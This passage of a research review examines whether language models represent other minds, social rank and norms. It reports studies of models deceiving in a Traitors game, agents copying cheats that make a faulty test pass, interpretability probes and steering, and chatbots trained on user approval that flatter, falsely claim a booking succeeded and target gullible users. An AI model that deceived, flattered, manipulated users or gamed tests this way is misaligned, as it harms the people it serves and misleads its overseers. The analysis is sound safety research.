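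Some of the evidence fits both readings. In Slater and colleagues' study, GPT-5's success at answering questions about beliefs was a poor predictor of its success at creating the same beliefs. This would be expected if the two tasks drew on separate skills, but also if GPT-5 used one general model for both and made unrelated mistakes in each. Uneven performance alone doesn't count against a general model either, since people are uneven too and are still credited with a theory of mind. They missed about one in six questions about false beliefs in the stories that Kouwenhoven and colleagues used, created the required false beliefs in little more than half of Slater and colleagues' tasks, and adapted poorly to the most sophisticated opponent in the letter game.

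Narrow skills better explain GPT-4o's results, because its inferences conflicted with its own predictions even within one simple story. A general but unreliable ability to track who knows what now seems the more likely explanation for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They succeeded at unfamiliar tasks where a memorised story would have helped little, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in its weakest condition when the instructions mentioned the other player's knowledge. This conclusion covers only beliefs and knowledge. GPT-4o did worst when it had to infer what someone wanted, and Slater and colleagues point out that their results don't show how well models handle desires or intentions.

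The most useful next step would be to repeat the consistency test on current models and have people answer the same questions. If the models' inferences still conflicted with their own predictions after a reminder, in stories short enough to rule out misreading, the case that they have a general model of other minds would be much weaker.

In practice, an agent may not have to consider other people unprompted. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a *harness*, the ordinary computer code that writes the model's prompts, calls its tools and keeps its records. The harness of the agent that posed as Marta could make it list what Tom knows before every message. With that list, the agent might avoid mistakes that the same language model would make on its own.

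## Whether language models track rank, ties and norms

A list of what Tom knows tells an AI system little about his company as a group, with its ranks, ties and norms.

In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) tested the simpler task of reading one relationship. They gave GPT-4o five successive conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student, and asked after each one how much the two trusted each other. When the student missed a second deadline without asking for help, GPT-4o's answer described the professor's trust in the student's competence as now fragile, but described both as wanting to repair the relationship. Its answer about an earlier conversation attributed advice to the professor that he never gave. A group is harder to read because twenty people have 20 × 19 = 380 one-way relationships, most of which an outsider can't see, and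 how two people treat each other often depends on a third.

### Deferring to rank

In 1972 the sociologist Joseph Berger and others paired Air Force enlisted men and told each that one of them outranked the other. The men judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white, saw their partner's choice, and could then change their own. They deferred more often to a partner they believed to be an officer, although rank was irrelevant to the task.

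Barkett replaced the servicemen with language models and the rectangles with film reviews. Two models separately rated how positive a review was, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each then received a description of the other and both ratings, and gave a final rating. A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01. Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. Others paired GPT-4.1 nano with the older and less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo.

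| Pair | Labels | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | First senior, second junior | 24% | 59% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | First senior, second junior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | First junior, second senior | 77% | 74% |

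Between identical models, the labels produced a clear hierarchy. In the last row, label and ability conflict, as in the stories where a sender looks important but lacks authority. GPT-4.1 nano should defer more if models go by the label, and GPT-3.5 Turbo should defer more if they go by ability. Both deferred about three quarters of the time, so the label had almost no effect. Barkett concludes that differences in ability override the label.

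The other rows give reasons to doubt this. When the mixed pair had no labels, the two models deferred equally often, so there is no sign that either registered which was more capable. GPT-3.5 Turbo also deferred at nearly the same rate whatever its label. It may ignore labels, but checking this would require pairs of two GPT-3.5 Turbos. GPT-4.1 nano did respond to being labelled senior, but in the conflict test it was labelled junior, and it already deferred in 76% of trials without that label. The high rates in mixed pairs could also come from the scoring. A model can't move towards a rating identical to its own, and two copies of one model probably give identical ratings more often than two different models do.

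The wording of the labels matters too. Qualifications, one of the most common trust signals among people, had very little effect in a pilot. When Barkett described only the partners' credentials and expertise, the junior model deferred 6 percentage points more than the senior one, a difference that chance could explain. The labels that worked also stated whose judgement took precedence, so Barkett thinks the models were following an instruction and not responding to status as people do.

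These results come from two small or old models from one company, which rated film reviews and interacted only once. The thesis also gives inconsistent trial counts, with 50 per condition in the methods and about 500 in the results. The models reacted only to their own rank, whereas the baboons that looked longer at an unlikely fight were reacting to the ranks of others, which is closer to knowing a hierarchy. A comparable test would have a model watch several colleagues disagree and then predict who will give way in a pair it hasn't seen.

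### Finding a hidden alliance

Games with secret roles test whether a player can work out who is allied with whom. In *The Traitors*, Curvo (2025) had ten copies of the same model play together. Three were traitors who knew one another, while the seven loyal players knew only how many traitors there were. Each night the traitors removed a loyal player, and each day the survivors talked and voted somebody out. The loyal players won by removing every traitor, and the traitors won once they equaled or outnumbered the loyal players. Each model played ten games.

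| Model | Traitors who survived | Loyal players' votes that hit a traitor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 56% |

A loyal player who votes at random in the first round has a 3 in 8 chance, or 38%, of picking a traitor. If the group hasn't caught anyone by the second vote, the chance is 3 in 6. GPT-4o's loyal players therefore did much worse than guessing, which suggests that the traitors' talk steered them into voting against one another. The three traitors always voted as a bloc, and everyone could see the votes. But a game in which the traitors lose nobody ends after two votes, so the loyal players in such a game had only one earlier vote to learn from.

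Curvo suggests that skill at deceiving may grow faster than skill at detecting deception. The games can't separate the two skills, because the same model played both sides of each game. GPT-4o's traitors may have survived because they lied well or because their victims were unusually gullible. Playing GPT-4o's traitors against DeepSeek-V3's loyal players would help show which. Results for the other two models also varied widely from game to game, and newer models might do better at both roles.

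### Ties and trust

The political scientist Robert Putnam argued that communities solve shared problems more easily when they have dense networks, trust, and norms of mutual help. Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this theory in *From Blueprint to Reality* by building SocaSim, a simulated community of language-model agents, and comparing some of the agents' decisions with those of real people.

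Twenty agents and 20 people aged 60 or over decided whether they would use a paid service that monitors an older person's health and calls for help after a fall. Each considered eight versions of the neighbourhood, which varied in whether the neighbours were close or hardly knew one another, whether the service was recommended by the community health centre or came from an unknown company, and whether the community had a tradition of mutual help. Across the eight versions, the shares of agents and people willing to use the service had a correlation of 0.974.

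A correlation this high is easier to reach than it sounds. All three features make the service more attractive, and an agent could succeed by noticing which descriptions sound favourable. Suppose people weight trust, mutual help and closeness in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. A rule that ignores the weights and just counts the favourable features would still have a correlation with people's answers of

(3 + 2 + 1) ÷ √(14 × 3) ≈ 0.93

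The agreement was also between groups of people and groups of agents. Ling and colleagues report that the agents' responses varied only a twentieth as much as people's. Among the poorest and least educated participants, one of the six people (16.7%) changed from no to yes in response to a closer neighbourhood or a tradition of mutual help, but none of the six agents did.

Ling and colleagues also found that the agents were less sensitive to a general norm of mutual help than to an explicit trust signal, such as a recommendation from a known authority. One would expect this from a system that follows trust signals but has a weaker grasp of how a community works. However, trust also had the largest effect on people, who responded only somewhat more evenly to the three features. The descriptions also told participants outright that they trusted the health centre, so an agent that said yes may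 have been accepting a stated fact about its own attitude rather than reacting to the centre's standing.

In the longer simulation, 20 agents proposed joint projects to one another, and each decided privately whether to keep its promises. Over 25 rounds the number of ties rose from about 30 to 65 of the 190 possible, and cooperation rose with it. This looks like agents building a society, but the program supplied much of the structure:

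- It began with ties mainly between agents of similar social class.
- It set higher initial trust within a class than between distant classes.
- It weakened an agent's norm of mutual help after ten rounds without any reciprocity.
- It told each agent, before a decision, its relationship to the partner and its trust and norm levels as numbers out of five.

Ling and colleagues removed the part of the program that supplied social class. Agents' scores for support within close groups fell from 6.95 to 5.95, and their scores for links between groups rose from 4.92 to 5.85. The language model by itself had produced hardly any division between the classes.

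In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) had two copies of a model exchange three friendly messages each. One copy then tried to change the other's mind on questions such as whether the moon has an atmosphere. The model generated one argument for each question, and the researchers reused it whether or not the copies had chatted first. All three models tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, were generally persuaded more often after the chat, although it was unrelated to the question and gave no evidence that the partner was reliable.

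Asking a language model whom it trusts is an unreliable way to find out who can influence it. Buyl and colleagues also gave models a psychological questionnaire about their trust in a partner and had them play games where they could invest money with that partner. The methods that most increased stated trust were not the ones that most increased investment or persuasion, and some correlations between these measures were strongly negative. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the models' stated trust mostly reflects a tendency to please.

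Neither project required a model to work out who is tied to whom from what people do. Researchers could test this by giving a model a company's messages with the job titles removed, asking it who goes to whom for advice, and using Krackhardt's measure to compare its answers with the staff's own. Ties that contradict the organisation chart would be the most informative.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

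Language models do much better at predicting everyday norms, at least for the United States. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or singing on a bus. Americans rated how appropriate each scenario was from 0 to 9, and the models estimated the average rating. GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, closer than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were each more accurate than at least 96% of participants.

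The comparison favours the models, because they predicted the average while people gave their own opinion. Someone who enjoys singing on buses but knows that most people dislike it would look inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard rather than a private taste. That is plausible, but a fair comparison would ask people to predict the average too.

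Different models tended to make the same mistakes. Three of the four rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models interpreted this as reading a novel, while people thought of hymns and prayers. All four also rated mumbling at the cinema as less appropriate than people did, perhaps because it sounds rude, though it disturbs others less than talking. In both cases, the models seem to have rated the behaviour by its usual associations rather than by what it does in that setting.

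Norms differ between groups, so a language model that tracks them should adjust its estimates to the group. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared estimates from four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with ratings by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as people's ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33.

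This resembles the benchmark on which a system that only follows the cue scores 90% because the cue is usually right. A general sense of good manners gives the right answer wherever a society's norms are typical, so only the exceptions show whether a model has learned that society's norms. The models got some exceptions right. They were fairly good at telling societies apart on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write about such differences, but bad at it for talking or reading a newspaper. Asking in the local language helped a little, but no model, asked in either English or Arabic, reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia. Eriksson and colleagues caution that the models may have learned more about particular societies than these questions brought out.

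Knowing a norm also involves knowing what happens to someone who breaks it. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that language models overestimate how much people punish and intervene. Proprietary models overestimated contempt from strangers and people with weak ties to the offender by up to 18 percentage points. The models had trouble predicting how people's reactions depend on their relationship to the offender. An agent with the same bias might predict that the whole office will turn on Tom for a lapse that only Marta would mind.

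### How rule-breaking spreads among agents

Groups of agents can develop norms of their own. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems. One of the tests that checked their code was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy a test and to report any task they couldn't complete. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating.

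Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Its agents cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions and see whether the automatic tests had accepted each one. Of the agents that saw a teammate cheat and have the work accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated. That is far below 94%, but about five times the rate among agents working alone.

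Vaid considers two explanations. The accepted cheat may act as permission, by showing what the group tolerates, or it may just supply a method that works. Two findings support permission. The labels affected what agents did even though the code was identical, and a single sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat without seeing an example. But many agents also copied cheats marked as rejected, which offer a method but no permission. And when lone agents saw a working cheat, attributing it to an accepted teammate made no difference.

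Even if permission is the right explanation, the agents didn't necessarily understand their team's norms. The written rule was still in force, and an automatic test has no authority to suspend it, just as the expenses software can't legalise a false claim. A teammate's reminder of the rule in the team chat was effective when the cheat had no label, leaving 20% of agents cheating, but 82% still cheated when the record showed that the test had accepted the cheat. This doesn't show that the agents lacked a model of the rules, since people also break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. The agents may have represented the rule correctly but given it less weight than the prospect of acceptance.

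Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this effect. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This could reflect a better grasp of who may change a rule, or only stronger training to obey written instructions. Vaid also cites an experiment by Hu and others in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

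In the largest experiment, Vaid connected GPT-5.6 Luna agents in networks of 256, let each agent see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat, with nothing labelled. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem nobody cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Where cheating did spread, it followed the ties of the network, but agents only had to read their neighbours' code and did not need to know that the network existed.

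## What is represented inside the models

The code from the agents that copied a teammate's cheat doesn't show whether they represented the rule against it. Asking a model for its reasons is also unreliable. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes that language models often give convincing but false explanations of their own answers. The reasoning that models write out before they answer may also become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

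Researchers can instead examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer and look for the kind of intervening variable that Whiten proposed, a single internal state that influences many answers.

### Reading a variable and changing it

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has a list of thousands of numbers, called its *activity*. The next layer updates this list using the activity of earlier tokens, so the activity at the end of a story can carry information from anywhere in the story.

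A *probe* is a simple formula that reads a variable from this activity. To find out whether a model registers who approves payments at Tom's company, researchers could take four steps:

1. Write several hundred stories, half with Helen approving payments and half with Omar.
2. Run the model on each story and record the activity *x* at one layer and one token.
3. Find weights *w* and a constant *b* for which p = σ(w·x + b) is close to 1 when Helen approves payments and close to 0 when Omar does.
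4. Test the formula on stories that played no part in choosing the weights.

The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If the activity consisted of only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of 0, then z would be 2.5 and the probe would give Helen a probability of 92%.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A car's warm bonnet shows that someone has driven it recently, but the warmth doesn't move the car. Similarly, a story about Helen may leave traces in the model's activity that don't affect its answers.

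An *intervention* changes the activity and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Researchers can copy activity from one story into the same place in another, or push the activity in a chosen direction:

x′ = x + N × v

Here *v* is the direction, often the weights of a probe, and *N* is the strength of the push. A strong push can disrupt almost any answer, so researchers also need to push in random directions for comparison.

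### Who saw what

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used both methods on Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk with or without Noor seeing. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contained. They then trained probes on the activity of attention heads, which move information between tokens, to detect whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it. The probes could detect whether the statement was true from many heads. They could not detect Noor's belief from most heads, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were right about it more than 80% of the time.

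The researchers then pushed the activity of the most informative heads in several directions while the model answered questions about characters' beliefs.

| Direction of the push | Correct when the character is mistaken | Correct when the character is right | Correct on both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Random | 33% | 97% | 32% |
| The character believes the statement | 30% | 96% | 29% |
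| The statement is false | 49% | 84% | 41% |
| The character believes it and it is false | 66% | 85% | 58% |

Pushing along the direction for the character's belief changed almost nothing, although a probe could read the belief from the same heads. Zhu and colleagues suggest that stronger signals about reality may have outweighed it. Pushing towards a belief that conflicts with reality doubled the model's accuracy on mistaken characters and improved its answers about what characters would do. However, part of the gain may have come from making the model more likely to answer that people are mistaken. In DeepSeek-7B, a similar push raised accuracy on mistaken characters from 47% to 74% but lowered it on characters who were not mistaken, and the share of stories where the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%.

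Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, went further and worked out the steps a model takes to answer questions about characters' beliefs. They mainly describe Llama-3-70B but also examined two other open models. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. The model then says what one of them believes a container holds.

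The model marks each person, container and drink by its order of appearance. It stores the marks for Carla and her container with the drink she poured. When a question mentions Carla and her container, copies of their marks reach the end of the text, where the model matches them with the stored ones and retrieves the mark for "second drink". The model then uses that mark to look up the word "coffee".

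To test this account, the researchers wrote a companion story that reversed the order of the people and containers and used new drinks, so that the answer to the same question was the first drink, tea. They copied the activity at the last token from the companion story into the original. If this activity already contained the answer, the model should output "tea". If it contained only the mark for "first drink", the model should output "beer", which is the first drink in the original but the wrong answer to both stories. The model output "beer" when the activity came from layers 34 to 52, and "tea" when it came from after layer 56. The output "beer" would be hard to explain without something like the marks.

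The same lookup could answer who poured what, which doesn't involve beliefs. The stories that specify who can see whom are more relevant here. If Carla can't see Bob, the correct answer to what she believes is in his container is "unknown". When the researchers copied in activity from a version in which she could see him, the model's answer changed to his drink. Copying the activity at the sentence about seeing was enough in layers 10 to 23, and copying it at the question was enough after layer 31. In between, the answer changed only if they copied both. Prakash and colleagues infer that the model keeps a mark in each place and has to match the two.

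This is good evidence that the models keep a small record of who saw what and use it to answer. But a deceiver in Tom's company would need a much more complex record. Each experiment used 80 stories that the model already answered correctly. Each story had two characters and stated who could see whom, which nobody tells a newcomer to an office.

### Estimates of the user

Models may also represent the person they are talking to. Chen and colleagues looked for estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot. They had language models generate thousands of conversations by role-playing users with an assigned trait, and trained two kinds of probe on these conversations. A *reading probe* used LLaMa2Chat-13B's internal activity at the end of an added sentence such as "I think the age of this user is". A *control probe* used the activity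 at the end of the user's message, just before the reply.

The researchers tested whether the estimates affected the replies by pushing the model's internal activity towards opposite traits, such as high and low status, and asking 30 questions per attribute. They counted a push as successful if GPT-4 could match the two replies to the right traits.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
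| Reading probe, accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Reading probe, successful pushes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probe, accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Control probe, successful pushes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The reading probes were slightly more accurate for every attribute, but the control probes were better at changing the replies. So even when a variable affects behaviour, the best direction for reading it may not be the best for changing that behaviour. The pushes could also have harmful effects. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first offered direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

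These results come from users who were written to fit a description. The gender conversations, for example, were written under instructions to reflect the user's gender, which invites stereotypes. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used conversations with real people and got much weaker results. They asked Kimi K2.6, a far more capable model, to infer seven attributes from a single conversation. It did better than always guessing the largest group on only two, gender and English proficiency. On education it scored 33 out of 100, while always guessing the largest group would have scored 60. Probes on two smaller models usually did better than such simple strategies in some later layers, but their scores were still low.

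One conversation may contain too little information about the user, so the low scores don't prove that the models have no user model. But Neplenbroek and colleagues also found that such estimates explain little of the advice people get. They added questions about salaries, benefits, health, law and politics to the end of the conversations. The salary a model recommended differed by up to $20,000 from one conversation to another, while the average difference between demographic groups was at most $571. The topic of the earlier conversation mattered more. The models recommended asking for higher salaries after a chat about luxury travel and lower ones after a chat about job searching.

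The effect of topic looks more like cue-following than like a model of the user. Some of the links make little sense. For example, people who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor. However, the researchers attached the questions to unrelated conversations, and people who bring up a salary in a real discussion may give a model more information about themselves.

### Units shared between tasks

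If a model has a general representation of other minds, it should use that representation in more than one kind of task. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use the same internal machinery for theory of mind and *pragmatics*, the understanding of implied meaning. For example, a guest who hears the host say "It's getting late" has to work out that the host wants them to leave.

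Researchers began by comparing the average scores of 48 open models on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions. The models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and the two averages had a correlation of 0.68. Better models tend to do better at everything, so this correlation alone is weak evidence that the two abilities rely on the same mechanisms. But theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two tests of general language ability did, after the researchers accounted for model size and whether the model had further training. A general ability to reason could still explain this, since neither language test measures reasoning well.

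Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked inside 20 of the models using *functional localisation*, a method from brain imaging. Neuroscientists compare brain activity during stories that require thinking about someone's mind with activity during similar stories that don't. In one story, a man drops his keys in a bowl and a woman moves them to a drawer while he is out running. Its counterpart describes a printed bus timetable that is now out of date. Both contain outdated information, but only the first involves a false belief. The researchers had GPT-5 write 1,400 such stories, based on four sets of material from brain-imaging studies, about false beliefs, intended meanings, economic games and moral responsibility.

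A *unit* here is one of the numbers in a layer's output. The researchers selected the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of the total, and disabled them by setting them to zero. As a control, they disabled the same number of units that had responded almost equally to both kinds. The table gives the estimated drop in performance across all models and methods of selection. An interval that includes zero means the data are compatible with no effect.

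| Comparison | Estimated drop | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind, selected units disabled | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Theory of mind, extra drop compared with control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Pragmatics, selected units disabled | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Pragmatics, extra drop compared with control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| General language, selected units disabled | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
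| Pragmatics, extra drop compared with general language | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

Units selected for their response to stories about minds also mattered for handling implied meaning, as would be expected if the two abilities shared machinery. The effect was small, however. On the log-odds scale normally used for such analyses, a model that got 70% of the theory-of-mind questions right would fall to about 64.5% with the selected units disabled and to about 65.9% with the control units disabled. Most of the drop therefore came from disabling units in general rather than the selected units in particular.

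The results for general language are inconclusive. Disabling the selected units had no reliable effect, but the interval is wide enough to include a drop as large as those for theory of mind and pragmatics. The researchers had predicted that pragmatics would suffer more than general language, but the data did not confirm this.

Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", and the detailed results support that caution. Disabling the selected units did more damage than disabling control units mainly when the units had been selected with the stories about false beliefs and economic games. Disabling units selected with the stories about intended meanings, which are closest to pragmatics, did not have the predicted effect, and the researchers find this puzzling. Disabling the selected units also hurt *entity tracking*, the ability to follow where things are in a story, about as much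 as it hurt the two social abilities. The shared machinery may therefore be a general form of record-keeping, like the lookups that Prakash and colleagues found. It could still be useful for social understanding, since an agent has to keep track of who holds which role, but it would not be specific to minds. The researchers add that their conclusions depend on whether the tests measure the right abilities, and that disabling whole groups of units gives only a coarse picture of what each unit does.

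### How trust concepts are arranged

Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, studied how a model arranges ideas related to trust. They used GPT-J-6B, an old and small open model. GPT-4o wrote 100 one-line stories in which Katherine trusts her colleague Alice and 100 in which she doesn't. The difference between GPT-J's average activity for the two sets gave a direction for trust. The researchers found directions for competence, honesty and other concepts in the same way, then compared each with trust using *cosine similarity*:

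cos(a, b) = (a·b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Confidence scored 0.92, competence 0.85 and honesty 0.74, but benevolence scored −0.14 and willingness to take a risk for the other person −0.85.

Debnath and colleagues averaged the scores of the concepts in each of five human theories of trust. Castelfranchi's theory, which treats trust as a set of beliefs about someone's competence, willingness and predictability, scored highest, at 0.73. Marsh's, which treats trust as something agents can calculate from experience, was second at 0.70. Mayer's, which defines trust as accepting vulnerability, scored 0.45. The gap between the top two is too small to mean much, because the theories share several concepts and each average covers ten concepts or fewer. The score for risk is also suspiciously extreme, since the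 stories described someone taking a risk to help a colleague. Any other systematic difference between the sets of stories, such as their length, would also affect the directions.

Similarity between concepts is weak evidence of how a model uses them, since a thesaurus also puts "trust" near "confidence" without making any decisions about trust. Debnath and colleagues suggest adding such directions to a model's activity to change its behaviour, but they did not test this. A useful experiment would add the "competent" direction to an agent's activity while it decides whether to rely on a colleague. If the agent relied on the colleague more but still gave the same answer about the colleague's rank, the direction probably influences its decisions about trust.

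### How much of a model researchers can explain

Researchers can now explain some narrow behaviours in detail. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons (individual units inside a layer) were enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B matched a verb to its subject, as in "the parents are". In a harder task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer.

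Working out who may approve a payment takes far more steps, and complete explanations of what a model does have proved hard to get. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed to understand neural networks fully but now focuses on work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text have made more progress, and Anthropic uses them to monitor its models, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

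Such a translation has the same weakness as a probe. If a tool translated an agent's internal activity as "Tom obeys Marta", researchers would have a reason to look for a representation of their relationship, but they would still have to change that activity and see whether the agent then approached someone else.

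## What training rewards and how AI systems use people's trust

A model can use what it has learned about Tom and Marta to help them or to harm them. Which it does depends partly on what its developers reward, and they often reward approval from paid raters or from users who click thumbs up or thumbs down.

Suppose Tom shows a chatbot an angry email he has written to Omar. One reply warns him that he will lose Omar's support if he sends it, and another praises the email as firm and fair. If people approve of such warnings 60% of the time and such praise 80% of the time, training on that approval will make praise more common, even though the warning would have helped Tom more. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) gives several reasons why people may approve of answers that don't serve their interests. They like to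 hear that they are right, they rate an answer before its consequences appear, and they often can't see what the system did.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured this divergence with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two were instructed to flatter the user, either mildly or strongly. When a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still ended with the right answer in 82% of cases, the ordinary version in 60% and the strongly flattering version in 9%. In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They rated the accuracy-first version 3.73 out of 5 for trust and the ordinary version 4.26. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of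 the others. However, the instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as its accuracy, so people may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

Flattery of this kind can depend on a single phrase. Naveed and Fain had the chatbots comment on poems, arguments and mathematical work, with and without a remark from the user. The ordinary version's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons with a clear winner when the user added "I really like" the work, and in 2% when the user claimed to dislike it. The work was the same each time, so a rule linking the user's remark to praise or criticism would be enough to produce the difference.

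### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a model directly on users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In each round, the researchers trained Llama to imitate the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid the lowest-rated sixteenth.

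At first every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, and such answers became common within a few rounds. The chatbot told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that her plan to take medicine from work and sell it was clever. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but got an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave low ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead. It could have found both tactics by trial and error, much as a drongo could settle on an alarm call that works.

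Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, would count the booking lie as deception whether or not the chatbot intended it. Their definition requires only that a signal leads the receiver to believe something false and to act in a way that benefits the sender. They also treat the incentive and the capability to deceive as separate conditions. Approval training supplies the incentive, but how much the chatbot has to know about its users depends on how those users differ from one another.

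Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot with simulated users, only 2% of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. These users discussed problems such as smoking or overspending, and background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The notes described the other 98% as independent. After training, the chatbot encouraged the gullible users' harmful habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

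An example with invented ratings shows why training can favour such selectivity:

| Chatbot's behaviour | Rating from gullible users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 5 | 8 | 7.94 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for gullible users only | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Encouragement raises the average rating only if the chatbot can accurately tell gullible users from the others. If it mistook more than about 1.4% of the others for gullible users, their low ratings would cancel out the gain. Selective exploitation of a small minority is therefore evidence that the system detects something about the person it is talking to, which is at least a minimal user model.

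A sceptic can reply that the chatbot needs only a few words in the text, and a follow-up experiment by Williams and colleagues supports this. Half of the simulated users now rewarded harmful encouragement, and the notes distinguished them from the rest only by saying that their favourite colour was red instead of blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target the gullible ones. Liking red doesn't make people easier to manipulate, so the chatbot was following a cue that identified which users to target, and that cue didn't have to represent anything about their minds.

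In another follow-up, both kinds of user opened the conversation identically, with no label identifying them, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by what they wrote later. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harmful behavior and in 20% of conversations with the others. This is better evidence of a user model, but another language model wrote the users' replies, and a few stock phrases may have revealed which type it was playing. The error rate matters more when few users are exploitable. With the invented ratings above, a chatbot that wrongly targets 20% of the other users still gains if half of all users are exploitable, but loses heavily if only 2% are.

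Researchers could separate the two explanations by setting the cues against each other, as the payment stories do with a sender's appearance and authority. They could train a chatbot on gullible users who all like red, then test it on gullible users who like blue and cautious users who like red. A chatbot that represents gullibility should still single out the gullible users, including those who show their gullibility in ways that were not in training.

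All of these users were simulated, and the largest model tested was a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback.
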